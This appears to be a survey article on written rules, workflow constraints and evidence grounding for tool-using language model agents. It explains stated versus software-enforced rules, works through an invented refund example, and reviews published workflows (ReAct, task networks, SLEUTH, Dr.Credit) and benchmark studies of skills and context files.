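# Structured instructions and workflow constraints for tool-using language model agents

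## What are structured instructions and workflow constraints?

A language model agent is a language model that calls software tools in a loop, reading their results until it finishes a task. People who deploy agents write rules for them in ordinary language about which steps to follow, which tools to use or avoid, and what to check before finishing. Structured instructions are rules like these arranged into a document that governs a whole task. Workflow constraints are the limits such a document sets on which actions the agent takes and in what order.

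An agent that can issue refunds spends real money, so its owner wants each refund to be based on information the agent looked up. The owner can write this requirement in one sentence. Whether that sentence reliably changes what the agent does has to be tested, and there is reason to doubt it because of how agents work.

### The agent loop

A language model takes in text and generates more text, one token at a time. A token is a short piece of text, such as a word or part of a word. Given the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. Software then samples one token using these probabilities, adds it to the end, and repeats the process. The text the model can use in a single request is called its context, which has a maximum length.

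A language model can only generate text, and it "never runs anything on its own," as Anthropic's *How tool use works* puts it. The developer gives the model a list of tools, each with a name, a description and a schema for its arguments. The model can generate a tool call, which is a structured request to run a named function with given arguments. A separate program, the harness, must carry out the request. The harness also runs the loop and controls what goes into the model's input.

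Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the cycle as it runs in Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent:

1. The harness assembles a prompt from the instructions, the tool definitions and the user's request.
2. The model generates a response, which is either a message to the user or a tool call.
3. If it is a tool call, the harness runs it and appends the call and its output to the prompt.
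4. The harness sends the longer prompt back to the model. The cycle continues until the model produces a message with no tool call in it.

Suppose a user asks for a diagram in a project's README file. The model first requests a shell command that prints the file. The harness runs the command, the file's text joins the context, and only now can the model propose an edit that fits what is there. The ordered record of tool calls, arguments and results is the trace. (Researchers call one widespread version of the loop, in which the model writes out some reasoning before each call, ReAct.)

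In this design, the harness resends the instructions with every request, along with everything that has happened since. A rule can affect the model's next output only if the rule's text is in the context.

### Kinds of rule and where they go

Written rules for agents come in three main kinds. A procedure is a fixed sequence of steps, with branches and conditions. A permitted tool set lists the tools the agent may use. A self-checking step requires the agent to examine its own work before it continues or finishes. Requirements about evidence, such as "answer only from the documents you retrieved", can take any of these forms: a step, a ban on some source, or a check at the end.

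The most familiar place for such rules is the system prompt, which the developer puts near the start of the context. Tool descriptions appear nearby and can also contain rules, such as that a payment tool needs a manager's approval above a certain sum. Coding agents also read context files, usually named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which give standing instructions for one code repository. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of more than 60,000 public repositories with such a file. Across the 138 coding tasks collected for the paper, the developers' own files averaged 641 words, and the longest had about 2,000. A typical file describes the repository's layout, the commands that build and test the code, and the project's style conventions.

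Position in the context matters because models do not give all text equal weight. Bolin explains that each message in Codex has a role, and that the roles, from highest rank to lowest, are system, developer, user and assistant. Codex puts a user's standing instructions in a message with the user role. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, also inserts CLAUDE.md as a user message, after the system prompt.

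A skill is a folder of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent loads when a task calls for it. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) compares writing a skill to writing an onboarding guide for a new employee. Under the open format in Agent Skills' *Specification*, the harness initially loads only each skill's name and description, about 100 tokens per skill, and the full instructions enter the context when the agent activates the skill. The model decides which skills to activate, as *SkillBuffBench* (Dong, Wei and colleagues, 2026) points out, though the harness determines which descriptions it can choose from. The format also has an experimental field, `allowed-tools`, that lists tools approved in advance to run. The specification doesn't require a harness to block unlisted tools, though an author could easily mistake the field for a limit.

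Company handbooks are the longest documents of the group. In *HANDBOOK.md*, Panavas, Minus and colleagues (2026) built a test around handbooks of 20 to 124 pages, stored as PDF, Word or HTML files among the other files in the agent's workspace. They observe that the rules for professional work are separate from the requests that start it. For example, if a message tells someone in the personnel office to dismiss a colleague today, whether the dismissal is allowed depends on a handbook paragraph that the message does not cite.

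These places differ in how reliably a rule reaches the model. The system prompt and tool descriptions are present from the first request. The model sees the text of a skill only if it judges from a short description that it needs the skill, and it sees a clause on page 70 of a handbook only if it opens the file and reads that far. The model can also lose rules when a conversation nears the context limit and the harness compacts it, replacing the history with something shorter. After compaction, Claude Code rereads the project's main CLAUDE.md from disk, but an instruction that the user gave only in conversation may be gone.

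### An instruction set for refunds

Lin, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *From Evidence to Action*, use the example of an agent that must refund a duplicate charge and then notify the customer. An invented instruction set for such an agent could look like this:

1. Call `list_charges` for the customer. Find the charge they dispute and the earlier charge it may repeat.
2. Call `get_charge` on each of the two.
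3. Treat the disputed charge as a duplicate only if both records show the same order number and the same amount, and both payments have settled.
4. If it is a duplicate and its record marks it as refundable, call `refund_charge` once, for the amount in the record. Otherwise refund nothing.
5. Call `send_message` to tell the customer the outcome.
6. Use only the four tools named above. Do not use `issue_credit`.
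7. Take every fact you act on from a tool result in this task, not from the customer's message.
8. Before you send the message, compare its charge, amount and refund number with the tool results, and correct any mismatch.

Lines 1 to 5 are a procedure with one branch. Line 6 sets the tool limit. The harness in this example also offers `issue_credit`, which adds store credit to an account. Line 7 is the evidence rule, and line 8 is the self-checking step. `list_charges` returns only an identifier, a date and an amount for each charge, while `get_charge` returns the order number, the payment status and whether the charge is refundable.

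A customer writes that the shop charged her twice for one order and asks for the second payment back. Here are two traces the agent might produce.

| Tool call | Checked run | Unchecked run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `list_charges` | C1 and C2, both $49.99, both on 3 March | C1 and C2, both $49.99, both on 3 March |
| `get_charge` on C1 | order 7731, settled | no call |
| `get_charge` on C2 | order 7731, settled, refundable | no call |
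| `refund_charge` on C2, $49.99 | success, refund R42 | success, refund R42 |
| `send_message` | reports refund R42 of $49.99 for C2 | reports refund R42 of $49.99 for C2 |

In both runs, the customer gets the same money and message, and the shop's database ends in the same state. An evaluator who looked only at the outcome would pass both.

In the unchecked run, though, the agent never saw an order number. It had only two equal payments on the same day and the customer's claim that they were for the same order. If she had bought the same item twice, once for herself and once as a present, the listing would have looked identical and the agent would have refunded a valid payment. The checked run would have found two different order numbers and stopped at line 4.

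Reading only one of the two records would not have been enough either. In their version of the case, Lin and colleagues insist that reading charge C1 establishes nothing about C2, even when the values match.

The unchecked run breaks lines 2, 3 and 7 but follows line 6, because it never calls `issue_credit`. It would also pass the final check in line 8, because the charge, amount and refund number in the message all match the tool results. As written, that check catches reporting errors but not a missing investigation. Comparing a draft with earlier results takes no tool call, so a reader of the trace cannot tell whether the agent did the check.

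How fully a trace satisfies the stated rules is its compliance, which researchers can score separately from whether the result is right.

### Stated rules and enforced rules

All eight lines are stated rules: they exist only as text that the model reads. What such text can do follows from how the model generates output. A tool call is a string of tokens $y_1, \dots, y_n$, and the probability that the model produces it in context $c$ is

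$$P(y \mid c) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(y_i \mid c, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1}).$$

Adding a rule to the prompt changes $c$, which changes every factor. A good rule makes the forbidden call much less likely but doesn't reduce its probability to zero, because the model ordinarily gives every token some chance. Some systems discard very unlikely tokens before sampling, but they select them by rank or probability, regardless of what a rule forbids. If line 2 leaves one chance in 200 that the agent refunds without checking, a shop handling 10,000 requests a month should expect about 50 unchecked refunds a month.

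An enforced rule is one that the harness or the tool applies, whatever the model decides. The shop can turn the second half of line 6 into an enforced rule by removing `issue_credit` from the harness. The model might still generate a call by that name, but the harness would have nothing to run. *LLM-as-Code* (2026) compares this with ordinary programming, where the language runtime guarantees that a loop runs the stated number of times. When a prompt asks a model to run a check before it writes data, the paper calls compliance "a probabilistic outcome".

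In its Claude Code documentation, Anthropic describes CLAUDE.md as "context, not enforced configuration" and warns that there is "no guarantee of strict compliance", especially when instructions are vague or conflict. For anything that must happen at a fixed point, such as before every commit, it tells users to write a hook, a command that the harness runs regardless of what the model chooses. For companies, a table in Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* assigns blocks on particular tools, commands or file paths to settings, which the software enforces. It assigns code style and "data handling and compliance reminders" to CLAUDE.md, where they are not enforced.

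Gloaguen and colleagues found that coding agents followed the instructions in context files well. But written instructions don't guarantee compliance, which matters most where a single violation could do serious harm.

*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) argues, without experiments, that taking away a tool or permission is real enforcement but usually ignores what the agent has already done. The refund agent needs `refund_charge` for legitimate refunds, so the shop cannot remove the tool, and the tool works whether or not the agent has read the two records. Enforcing lines 2 and 3 requires a gate, a software check that uses the trace so far to allow or reject a proposed call before it runs.

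Software can't enforce some rules because nobody can define a violation precisely enough for a program to detect it. *From Alignment to Access Control* (2026) gives the example of sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter and agree, and accepts that only probabilistic methods will work for it. The paper criticizes leaving a rule to the prompt when the rule has an exact definition and a software check is available. It calls rules left to the prompt in this way "Pretty Please" requests.

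A limit often exists both in software and as text. Codex confines its shell tool to a sandbox, a restricted area of the machine, and also puts a message in the context that explains the restrictions so the model can plan with them in mind. The sandbox covers only the shell tool, and Bolin notes that tools supplied by outside servers have to enforce their own limits.

### Grounding and correctness

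The evidence rule in line 7 requires grounding, which means that an answer or action is supported by evidence the agent obtained during the task. The grading prompt in *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* (2026) tests an agent's factual claims against "the tool outputs it actually received" and treats general background knowledge as neither grounded nor ungrounded.

An answer is correct if it matches the facts, whether or not it is grounded. Both refunds were correct, but only the checked one was grounded. Real agents also produce correct but ungrounded answers. In a case study in *Exploring Agentic Tool-Calling Decisions via Uncertainty-Aligned Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an agent had to set the priority of a support ticket according to the number of characters in two text files. It ran the counting command on the folder's name instead of on the files, never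 obtained the counts, and set the priority to 2 anyway. That priority happened to be correct because the true counts were 20 and 18, and neither was above the threshold of 20.

An agent can also be grounded and still be wrong, because the evidence that supports its action may be false. If a fault in the payment system had recorded order 7731 on a charge that belonged to another order, the agent could follow all eight lines and still refund a valid payment.

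How strictly to define support is less settled. Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, a language for writing checkable rules about traces, use a test that a program can apply:

$$\kappa_{\text{ground}} \equiv \forall e \in \mathrm{ent}(a),\ e \in \mathrm{out}(\tau)$$

Here $\mathrm{ent}(a)$ is the set of identifiers, file paths and numbers in the final answer $a$, and $\mathrm{out}(\tau)$ is the set of such items in the tool outputs of the trace $\tau$. The answer passes if every item in $\mathrm{ent}(a)$ is also in $\mathrm{out}(\tau)$. This test catches an agent that recites a file path from memory, but it passes any answer that contains no such items, including a refusal. It would also pass the unchecked refund, since C2, $49.99 and R42 all appear in that run's tool outputs. The test looks only for individual items, so it doesn't detect that the agent never checked the relation between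 two charges.

Lin and colleagues instead attach the requirement to the action. For each consequential action, they list the facts it depends on, and they count the action as supported only if the agent established all of those facts about the right entity before acting. A refund of C2 would need evidence that C2 repeats C1, that it is refundable and that the amount is right. The unchecked run established only the amount. This stricter definition requires somebody to write the list of required facts for every task.

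*Lazy Grounding* (2026) identifies an error in search agents for which the two definitions also give different results. The agent finds true evidence about a similar question and presents the answer to that question as the answer to the user's. Every name and number in the answer may come from a retrieved page, so the item-by-item test can pass it, but a test that ties evidence to the right entity would not.

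Both tests use the trace, which records what information was available to the agent and what it then did, so neither can show what the model relied on. Even in the checked run, where both records were in its context, the model may have issued the refund because the customer asked for it.

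## What do such workflows look like in published research?

Workflows in research papers are longer than the eight-line refund rules, and most pair the text with software that checks part of it. It is therefore hard to tell what caused a reported improvement, because the instructions, the checks and sometimes the model all changed together. The workflows below are all meant to make an agent work from what it has looked up, and they differ mainly in what happens when it doesn't.

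### ReAct: teaching the loop by example

In *ReAct*, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) introduced the version of the agent loop in which the model writes out its reasoning between tool calls. They call a piece of reasoning a thought and a tool's result an observation. Formally, they extend the agent's set of actions $A$ to $A \cup L$, where $L$ is the space of all language. A thought is an action from $L$ that changes nothing outside the context but can influence everything the model generates afterwards.

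The researchers taught the model this pattern by including worked examples in the prompt. For HotpotQA, a set of questions that each need facts from at least two Wikipedia passages, they wrote six solved questions by hand. The thoughts in these examples split up the question ("I need to search x, find y, then find z"), pick out a fact from a page, or rephrase a failed search. The agent had three actions: `search` returned the first five sentences of a Wikipedia page, `lookup` found the next sentence containing a given string, and `finish` submitted an answer.

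The baselines use the same examples with parts deleted. One omits the thoughts, so the model learns only to act, and another omits the actions and observations, so it learns to reason from memory. The scores below are for PaLM-540B, a Google model of the time, on HotpotQA and on FEVER, which tests whether a model can check claims against Wikipedia.

| Prompt | HotpotQA, exact match (%) | FEVER, accuracy (%) |
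| --- | --- | --- |
| Question and answer only | 28.7 | 57.1 |
| Reasoning only | 29.4 | 56.3 |
| Actions only | 25.7 | 58.9 |
| ReAct | 27.4 | 60.9 |
| ReAct, with a vote among 21 reasoning-only answers if it runs out of steps | 35.1 | 62.0 |

On HotpotQA, looking things up with ReAct produced slightly fewer correct answers than reasoning from memory, but the answers were better grounded. Yao and colleagues labelled 200 traces by hand, half with correct answers and half with wrong ones. Among correct answers, 14% of the reasoning-only traces contained invented facts or reasoning, compared with 6% for ReAct. Among wrong answers, invention accounted for 56% of the reasoning-only failures and none of ReAct's. Of ReAct's wrong answers, 47% came from reasoning errors, including loops in which the model repeated the same thoughts and actions, and 23% came from searches that returned nothing useful.

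The larger gains came in ALFWorld, a text game in which the agent finds and moves household objects. The best ReAct prompt completed 71% of games, against 45% for the best actions-only prompt. Researchers dispute whether the thoughts caused this improvement. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) attributes performance on tasks like ALFWorld to how closely the examples resemble the task, and reports that even replacing words with synonyms could reduce it. The original results had also suggested that performance was sensitive to the examples. Yao and colleagues tried six ReAct prompts for each type of task, differing only in which two of three worked examples they contained and in what order, and success ranged from 48% to 71%. The criticism concerns decision-making tasks, so it doesn't affect the counts of invented facts on HotpotQA.

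### A task network with a second model as checker

ReAct leaves the order of work to the model. Hsiao, Roberts and Smith (2025), in *Procedural Knowledge Improves Agentic LLM Workflows*, gave the agent a hierarchical task network, a procedure in the form of a tree. Each task either splits into an ordered list of subtasks or is small enough to do directly. For a travel request, the top task splits into taking notes on the request, then choosing a departing flight, a returning flight and a place to stay. Every task also has an "effect", a sentence describing what must be true once the task is finished, and a list of files that a checker should read.

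The agent works in a folder of text files and has four actions: read, write, append and verify. Each cycle runs as follows:

1. The harness builds a prompt from the current task and its effect, the agent's notes file, the last ten commands and the output of the latest one.
2. The model replies with an observation, a thought and one action.
3. If the action is to read or change a file, the harness carries it out. If the model has changed `solver.py`, the harness also runs that program, which is how the agent calls the flight search.
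4. If the action is verify, the harness sends the effect and the listed files to a second model call. A reply containing "PASS: TRUE" moves the agent to the next task. Otherwise the agent gets the checker's feedback and stays where it is.

The prompt includes an evidence rule: "Justify each step with something from existing notes or previous responses." No software checks whether the agent follows it. For the departing flight, the second model checks only the step's effect, which requires the notes to contain a flight number and cost that fit the request. This model receives the notes, the request and the problem description, but not the output of the flight search. An agent that wrote down an invented flight at a plausible price could therefore pass this step, although the separate test programs that scored the final answers should catch the error.

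On 43 travel requests, an agent running GPT-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, never chose a correct departing flight without the network. With a network written by the researchers, it got the departing flight right in 81.4% of cases, both flights in 60.5%, and both flights and the hotel in 39.5%. Hsiao and colleagues explain the benefit with a simple inequality. Splitting a task into subtasks $\kappa_0, \dots, \kappa_{n-1}$ helps if

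$$P(\text{full task}) < \prod_{j=0}^{n-1} P(\kappa_j),$$

and they expect each factor on the right to be high because the model deals with a smaller problem at each step. The travel results also show the limit of this approach. Among runs that had succeeded so far, about 74% went on to get the return flight right and about 65% the hotel, so even fairly reliable steps multiply out to a 39.5% chance of finishing the whole job.

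The gains were large in other tasks too. In a block-stacking puzzle with up to nine blocks, GPT-oss-120b still succeeded about 70% of the time with the network on problems where it succeeded less than 5% of the time without one. A network that Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote from the problem description also improved results over using no network, though how it compared with the human-written one varied.

These gains can't be credited to the written procedure alone. The network also supplied advice about the problem, such as unstacking all the blocks first. It gave the agent one small task at a time and had a second model check each step, while the baseline had only one overall task to verify. No experiment separated the effects of these changes. In the baseline, GPT-oss-120b also kept alternating between the same two files, rereading them until it ran out of cycles. Hsiao and colleagues note that adding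 a demand for notes on both files to the overall goal relieves this in problems such as block stacking, so some of the network's advantage may come from a single instruction that prevented the rereading.

A different failure appeared in a test where the agent had to find a dish that fits a list of ingredients. Without the network, GPT-oss-120b answered quickly and was wrong all 20 times. The researchers suggest it treated the request as a question to answer directly and skipped the recipe database. With the network, which included a step for understanding the tools, it succeeded 25% of the time.

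### Working notes with sources

The task network never asks where a note came from. Liu (2026), in *Track, Rank, Crack*, makes sources part of the notes themselves. The workflow, called SLEUTH, targets questions that need a chain of lookups, in which early findings get buried under later search results. After every tool call, the prompt requires the model to write out three lists in full:

- **Confirmed facts**, each with the title of its source.
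- **Active hypotheses**, which are candidate answers with a confidence level and the numbers of the facts for and against them.
- **Open questions**, each with a proposed search and a priority.

The model should then run the search attached to its most important open question. One test question was who won the IndyCar race in the largest city of the home state of the performer of *Mingus Plays Piano*. The SLEUTH agent recorded that Charles Mingus made the album, that he was born in Arizona and that Phoenix is the state's largest city. It found the winner, Mario Andretti, on turn 11. A ReAct agent retrieved the same four key paragraphs but repeated searches for facts it had already established, and ran out of its 20 turns.

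The agent must also copy its final answer verbatim from its confirmed facts, so that a fact recorded as "1964 to 1974" does not become "1964-1974". If the agent reaches turn 14 with at least two confirmed facts, the harness sends it an instruction to stop searching and answer from what it has.

Liu tested several versions with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 405 questions that each need four linked facts. The harness did not enforce the format of the notes in these runs.

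| Version | Exact match (%) |
| --- | --- |
| ReAct | 42.0 |
| ReAct with the message at turn 14 | 42.2 |
| Free-form notes | 41.7 |
| Confirmed facts only | 49.9 |
| Facts and questions | 47.7 |
| Facts and hypotheses | 48.9 |
| All three lists, no message | 49.1 |
| All three lists with the message | 53.1 |

Most of the gain comes from the list of sourced facts, and free-form notes have no effect. The message helps only an agent that already keeps the lists. Without the message, the SLEUTH agent ran out of turns on 24.7% of questions, and in 92% of those cases the correct answer was already in its history. Other stopping rules did worse. An agent that searched freely and checked its chain of reasoning only at the end scored 42.5%.

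The written instructions probably explain the improvement here, since the model, the tools and the turn limit stayed the same. The effect of the copying rule is less clear, because no version keeps the fact list without the rule. Copied wording alone can't explain the result. Exact match could inflate the score of any agent that copies, but the gap is about the same size on a looser score based on shared words (62.2 against 50.3 for ReAct).

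The rule also grounds the answer only in the agent's own notes. No step checks whether a confirmed fact appears in the source named beside it or is the right fact for the question. One question depended on the city where a person went to work during the California gold rush. The agent correctly confirmed that Samuel Brannan had worked in San Francisco, then looked for cities that border it. The intended city was Sacramento. The prompt has no instruction to retract a fact, and the agent did not explore another reading of the question.

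Liu also gave the same prompt to GLM-5, which followed it on only about 15% of turns. The model scored 29.9% on the four-fact questions, worse than its 37.8% with the simpler ReAct prompt. Liu then rewrote the prompt with clearer markers between sections and added a software check that rejected any reply without the proper notation and asked again. The score rose to 48.9%. Liu attributes the gain to holding the model to its instructions, but reports scores only for both changes together, so how much the enforcement improved the answers is unclear. The rewritten prompt alone raised the share of compliant turns to about 90%, and the software check added only about nine percentage points. The results do suggest that a demanding format can be worse than a simple one when the model mostly ignores it.

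### Questions before actions

SLEUTH deals with answers, but Lin and colleagues tried a related procedure for agents that change things, as in their refund example above. They tested it on SafeActBench, their own set of tasks, which counts a run as successful only if the agent obtained the required evidence before each action.

Before acting, the agent lists questions whose answers could change what it does. It submits them in batches of one to three, pairing each question with a tool and its arguments. The harness runs the calls in order and stores every response in a ledger, which the agent can search without making new calls. A question that depends on an earlier result has to wait for the next batch.

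The agent then proposes an action and justifies it with a list of entries of the form

$$b_i = (q_i, s_i, R_i, e_i).$$

Here $q_i$ is a question, $s_i$ is the status of the condition (supported, missing or violated), $R_i$ is the set of tool calls the agent cites, and $e_i$ is an explanation of how they bear on the question. For the refund, the agent might ask in one entry whether C2 has the same order number as C1, mark this as supported, and cite the two `get_charge` calls.

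The software checks that each entry has the right structure, that the cited calls exist, and that the proposed action has a valid form. The agent can revise an invalid proposal once. Only the model judges whether the cited calls support the claim, so an entry that cited the record of C1 as proof that C2 is refundable would pass. An entry that cites nothing also passes if it gives a reason, because some conditions follow from the task description.

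The results were mixed. The table gives each model's success rate in percent, without and with the procedure, in its usual harness. The last column also includes tasks in which the agent should investigate and then do nothing.

| Model | One action | Chain of actions | Branching actions | All |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5 | 60.3 → 66.4 | 60.6 → 47.7 | 65.9 → 39.4 | 62.6 → 53.5 |
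| GPT-5.6 Sol | 52.7 → 74.0 | 58.3 → 57.6 | 64.4 → 32.6 | 60.7 → 58.1 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 58.8 → 78.6 | 59.8 → 78.8 | 53.8 → 65.2 | 62.1 → 73.7 |
| GLM-5.2 | 32.1 → 27.5 | 12.1 → 13.6 | 34.1 → 26.5 | 28.6 → 25.8 |

With the procedure, three of the four models did better when there was a single action to justify, two of them by about 20 points. Three of the four did worse on branching tasks, where some actions depend on the results of several others. Part of GPT-5.6's decline may be technical, because only 88.8% of its runs with the procedure finished. The procedure combines the instructions with the ledger and the checks, so the gains on single actions can't be attributed to the instructions alone.

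Lin and colleagues also built a version in which the software gathers some of the evidence. In tasks with several actions, it queries the information tools automatically, and these calls count against the agent's budget. This version raised overall success in all ten combinations of model and harness tested, but by one point or less in seven of them. The largest gain, 16.2 points, came with GLM-5.2 in its usual harness. Its success rose from 12.1% to 58.0% on chains and from 34.1% to 68.0% on branching tasks, but only from 32.1% to 33.0% on single actions, for which the paper describes no automatic collection. The same model had gained almost nothing when it had to choose the queries itself. These results suggest that automatic collection caused the gain, although in the other harness GLM-5.2 improved on chains but not on branching tasks.

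### A research agent trained to gather evidence

All these workflows leave the model unchanged, but Yao and colleagues had already found that further training could help. When they prompted smaller versions of PaLM with ReAct examples, the models did worse than with any of the simpler prompts. After they trained the models further on 3,000 successful ReAct traces, ReAct became the best of the four methods.

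*Dr.Credit* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains an agent that writes research reports. The agent can search the web and open pages. Its prompt allows one tool call per turn and lets the report cite only pages that the agent has successfully opened. These rules are ordinary, but the way training rewards the search for evidence is new.

Each training question comes with a rubric, a list of requirements that a good report should meet. For each requirement, a judge model records the supporting points the agent has found so far. When the agent opens a page, the judge compares it with these records and, for each requirement, gives 0 for nothing new, 0.2 for partial new support, or 0.5 for valuable new evidence. The page's credit is the sum of these scores, capped at 1. A search earns credit for useful pages that the agent later opens from its results, and less credit for useful snippets from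 results it never opens.

Training compares eight attempts at the same question. Each research turn $t$ in attempt $i$ gets the combined signal

$$\tilde{A}_{i,t} = A_i^{O} + A_{i,t}^{rg},$$

where $A_i^{O}$ measures how good the final report was compared with the other attempts, and $A_{i,t}^{rg}$ measures how much new evidence the turn produced compared with other turns. A positive signal makes the model more likely to repeat what it did. The score for the final report includes the quality of its citations.

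The base model, Qwen3-8B, averaged 37.6 out of 100 on four report-writing benchmarks when it used the same tools. Training on 1,505 example traces raised this to 52.4. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only the final report raised it to 58.2, and adding credit for evidence raised it to 61.7. Kimi K3, a far larger model, scored 63.6 with these tools. Removing the record of earlier evidence lowered the average on three of the benchmarks by 3.0 points, and removing the evidence credit entirely lowered it by 3.5. With a limit of eight turns, the agent trained with evidence credit wrote better reports than the agent rewarded only for the final report did at any limit up to fourteen.

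The matched comparison between 58.2 and 61.7 isolates the evidence credit, so Zhu and colleagues can attribute that gain to the training method. Their ablations change the training signal but not the prompt's rules, so they can't show what the citation rule contributes or whether the untrained model would have followed it.

### Which rules the software enforces

The table separates each workflow's stated rules from the limits and checks that software applies. In every workflow, a model rather than software judges whether the evidence supports the answer or action.

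| Workflow | Stated only | Applied by software |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ReAct, Yao and colleagues | Reason between actions and draw facts from observations, both taught by example | Three available actions; a step limit |
| Task network, Hsiao and colleagues | Take notes after reading; justify each step from notes or earlier responses | File permissions; order of tasks; no next task until a second model passes the current one |
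| SLEUTH, Liu | Give a source for each fact; pursue the top open question; copy the answer from confirmed facts | 20-turn limit; delivery of the message at turn 14; for GLM-5 only, the format of the notes |
| Question-guided procedure, Lin and colleagues | Ask the questions that matter; mark each condition honestly; cite calls that support it | One to three queries per batch; call budget; checks on the structure of entries and the existence of cited calls |
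| Dr.Credit, Zhu and colleagues | One tool call per turn; cite only opened pages | Two available tools; rewards for new evidence and good citations, during training only |

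## Do written procedures improve an agent's results?

Researchers test the effect of a written procedure by running the same model in the same harness on the same task, with and without the text. The results look contradictory. In the largest test, skills written for each type of task raised success by 16.6 percentage points on average, while context files for code repositories made no significant difference. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what the texts contain and which tasks the researchers chose. The studies mostly measure task success, so they show whether a procedure is useful but reveal little about whether it makes an agent gather evidence before acting.

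### Skills written for the type of task

*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) collects 87 tasks from eight fields, including natural science, finance and software engineering. Each task comes with skills for that type of problem and a program that checks the result. The skills are not allowed to contain the solution to the task. The task's instructions never name the skills, so the agent has to choose them itself. The researchers tested 18 combinations of model and harness, with three runs per task in each condition.

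Average success rose from 33.9% to 50.5%. Every combination improved, by as little as 4.1 points for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and as much as 25.7 for GLM 5.1. Since an agent that already succeeds often has less room to improve, the researchers also report a normalized gain,

$$g = \frac{p_{\text{skill}} - p_{\text{none}}}{1 - p_{\text{none}}},$$

where $p_{\text{skill}}$ and $p_{\text{none}}$ are the success rates with and without skills. GPT-5.5 in Codex went from 46.8% to 66.5%, so the skills closed 37% of the gap to a perfect score.

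The gain was 28.8 points in natural science, 11.6 in software engineering and 9.7 in mathematics and operations research. Li, Liu and colleagues suggest that models learned the usual procedures of software work in training but saw less of the specialized ones. The gain varied far more between individual tasks. Success rose from 1.9% to 94.4% on one task and fell on 13 of the 87.

The average probably overstates how much a skill would help on an arbitrary task, because the organizers rejected candidate tasks on which skills made no measurable difference. Ready-made scripts with well-chosen default settings appeared repeatedly among the ten tasks with the largest gains, so part of the improvement comes from working code rather than written instructions. The researchers also did not test adding an equal amount of irrelevant text, so the effect of the extra context by itself is unknown.

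In *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran the same 87 tasks with three models in three harnesses. Skills again improved results in all nine combinations, by 4.6 to 19.5 points. The gain for GPT-5.5 in Codex was 11.9 points, smaller than the 19.7 in the original study, even though Cheng and colleagues told the agents to use the skills.

They also tested skills from public marketplaces on the 23 tasks that come with a single skill. GPT-5.5 in Codex succeeded 36.2% of the time without a skill, 49.3% with the benchmark's own skill, and 42.0% with the marketplace skill that a model had ranked as most relevant. For a smaller model, Qwen3.5-27B in the OpenCode harness, the top-ranked marketplace skill lowered success from 17.4% to 14.5%. These differences are rough because there were only 23 tasks, but they suggest that a skill found by topic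 helps less than one selected for the task. For example, one marketplace skill converted medical units, but only if the agent already knew each value's unit, and working that out was part of the task.

### Context files for code repositories

The study by Gloaguen and colleagues is the main evidence against a general benefit. They tested four coding agents on 138 tasks they had assembled from 12 repositories, and on 300 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a standard set of bugs from popular Python projects. Each agent worked either with no context file or with one that a model had generated. On the 138 tasks, they also tested context files that the projects' developers had written.

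| Comparison | Average change in success | p-value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Generated file against none, SWE-bench Lite | −0.5% | 0.87 |
| Generated file against none, 138 tasks | −2% | 0.37 |
| Developers' file against none, 138 tasks | +2.4% | 0.21 |

A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the file had no effect, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. The p-values for these comparisons are all well above that. The current version of the study reports no significant change in success in either direction, although later papers sometimes cite it as showing that context files lower success. The study also finds that developers' files work better than generated ones (p = 0.038).

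Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, reached a similar result with newer models. The study gave Claude Code and Codex tasks from three repositories under three conditions: no context file, the full file in every prompt, and a set of reference pages that the agent could open on demand. In that order, Claude Code succeeded in 53.3%, 55.6% and 55.6% of runs, and Codex in 58.8%, 56.9% and 52.9%. The study is small, with 15 tasks for one agent and 17 for the other. Khatri calculates that it would detect a true difference of 30 percentage points only 57% of the time.

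Khatri then looked at the runs that had nearly passed. In one, the agent wrote code that retried after a failure when it should have renewed a login token before it expired. In another, it wrote an optimization with a bug. No description of the repository would have corrected either mistake. Much of the contrast with *SkillsBench* probably arises because an agent can discover most of what a typical context file contains by looking around the repository, whereas a good skill explains how to do a specialized kind of work.

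Both studies count a task as solved if the code passes tests, and tests rarely check whether the code follows the project's conventions. A context file meant to enforce those conventions could therefore get agents to follow them without changing the score.

### A null result with little room to improve

*When Skills Don't Help* (Chacko, Islam and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed 180 runs of an agent on 15 security exercises. Every run used Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the same tools. Only the amount of written guidance changed, in four steps from 591 to 36,001 tokens.

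| Guidance | Tokens | Successful runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tool definitions only | 591 | 35 of 45 |
| Lessons from earlier runs | 12,865 | 37 of 45 |
| Structured procedure with templates | 17,253 | 38 of 45 |
| Both, plus navigation documents | 36,001 | 39 of 45 |

The difference between the first and last rows is 8.9 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −6.8 to +24.6. A test across all four conditions gives p = 0.71, and one for a steady upward trend gives p = 0.25. This evidence doesn't fully support the paper's title. The interval includes zero, but also the average gain from *SkillsBench*, so the two studies don't contradict each other.

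Chacko and colleagues acknowledge that guidance had little room to improve results, since their agent already succeeded in 77.8% of runs without it. Khatri had a similar problem, since most of his tasks were ones an agent either always or never solved. Tasks that were borderline for one agent were often not borderline for the other, so two studies could use the same repositories with different agents and reach different conclusions. *Evolving to Match Capabilities* (2026) addresses this by testing models of different strengths. It counts a task as sensitive to a skill if the strongest models benefit, or if those models already average at least 0.95 without the skill and mid-level models benefit.

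### Did the agent load the procedure?

A procedure can fail to help because the agent never read it, because the agent read it but didn't follow it, or because following it didn't improve the results. Traces of the agent's run can distinguish these cases, but success rates alone can't.

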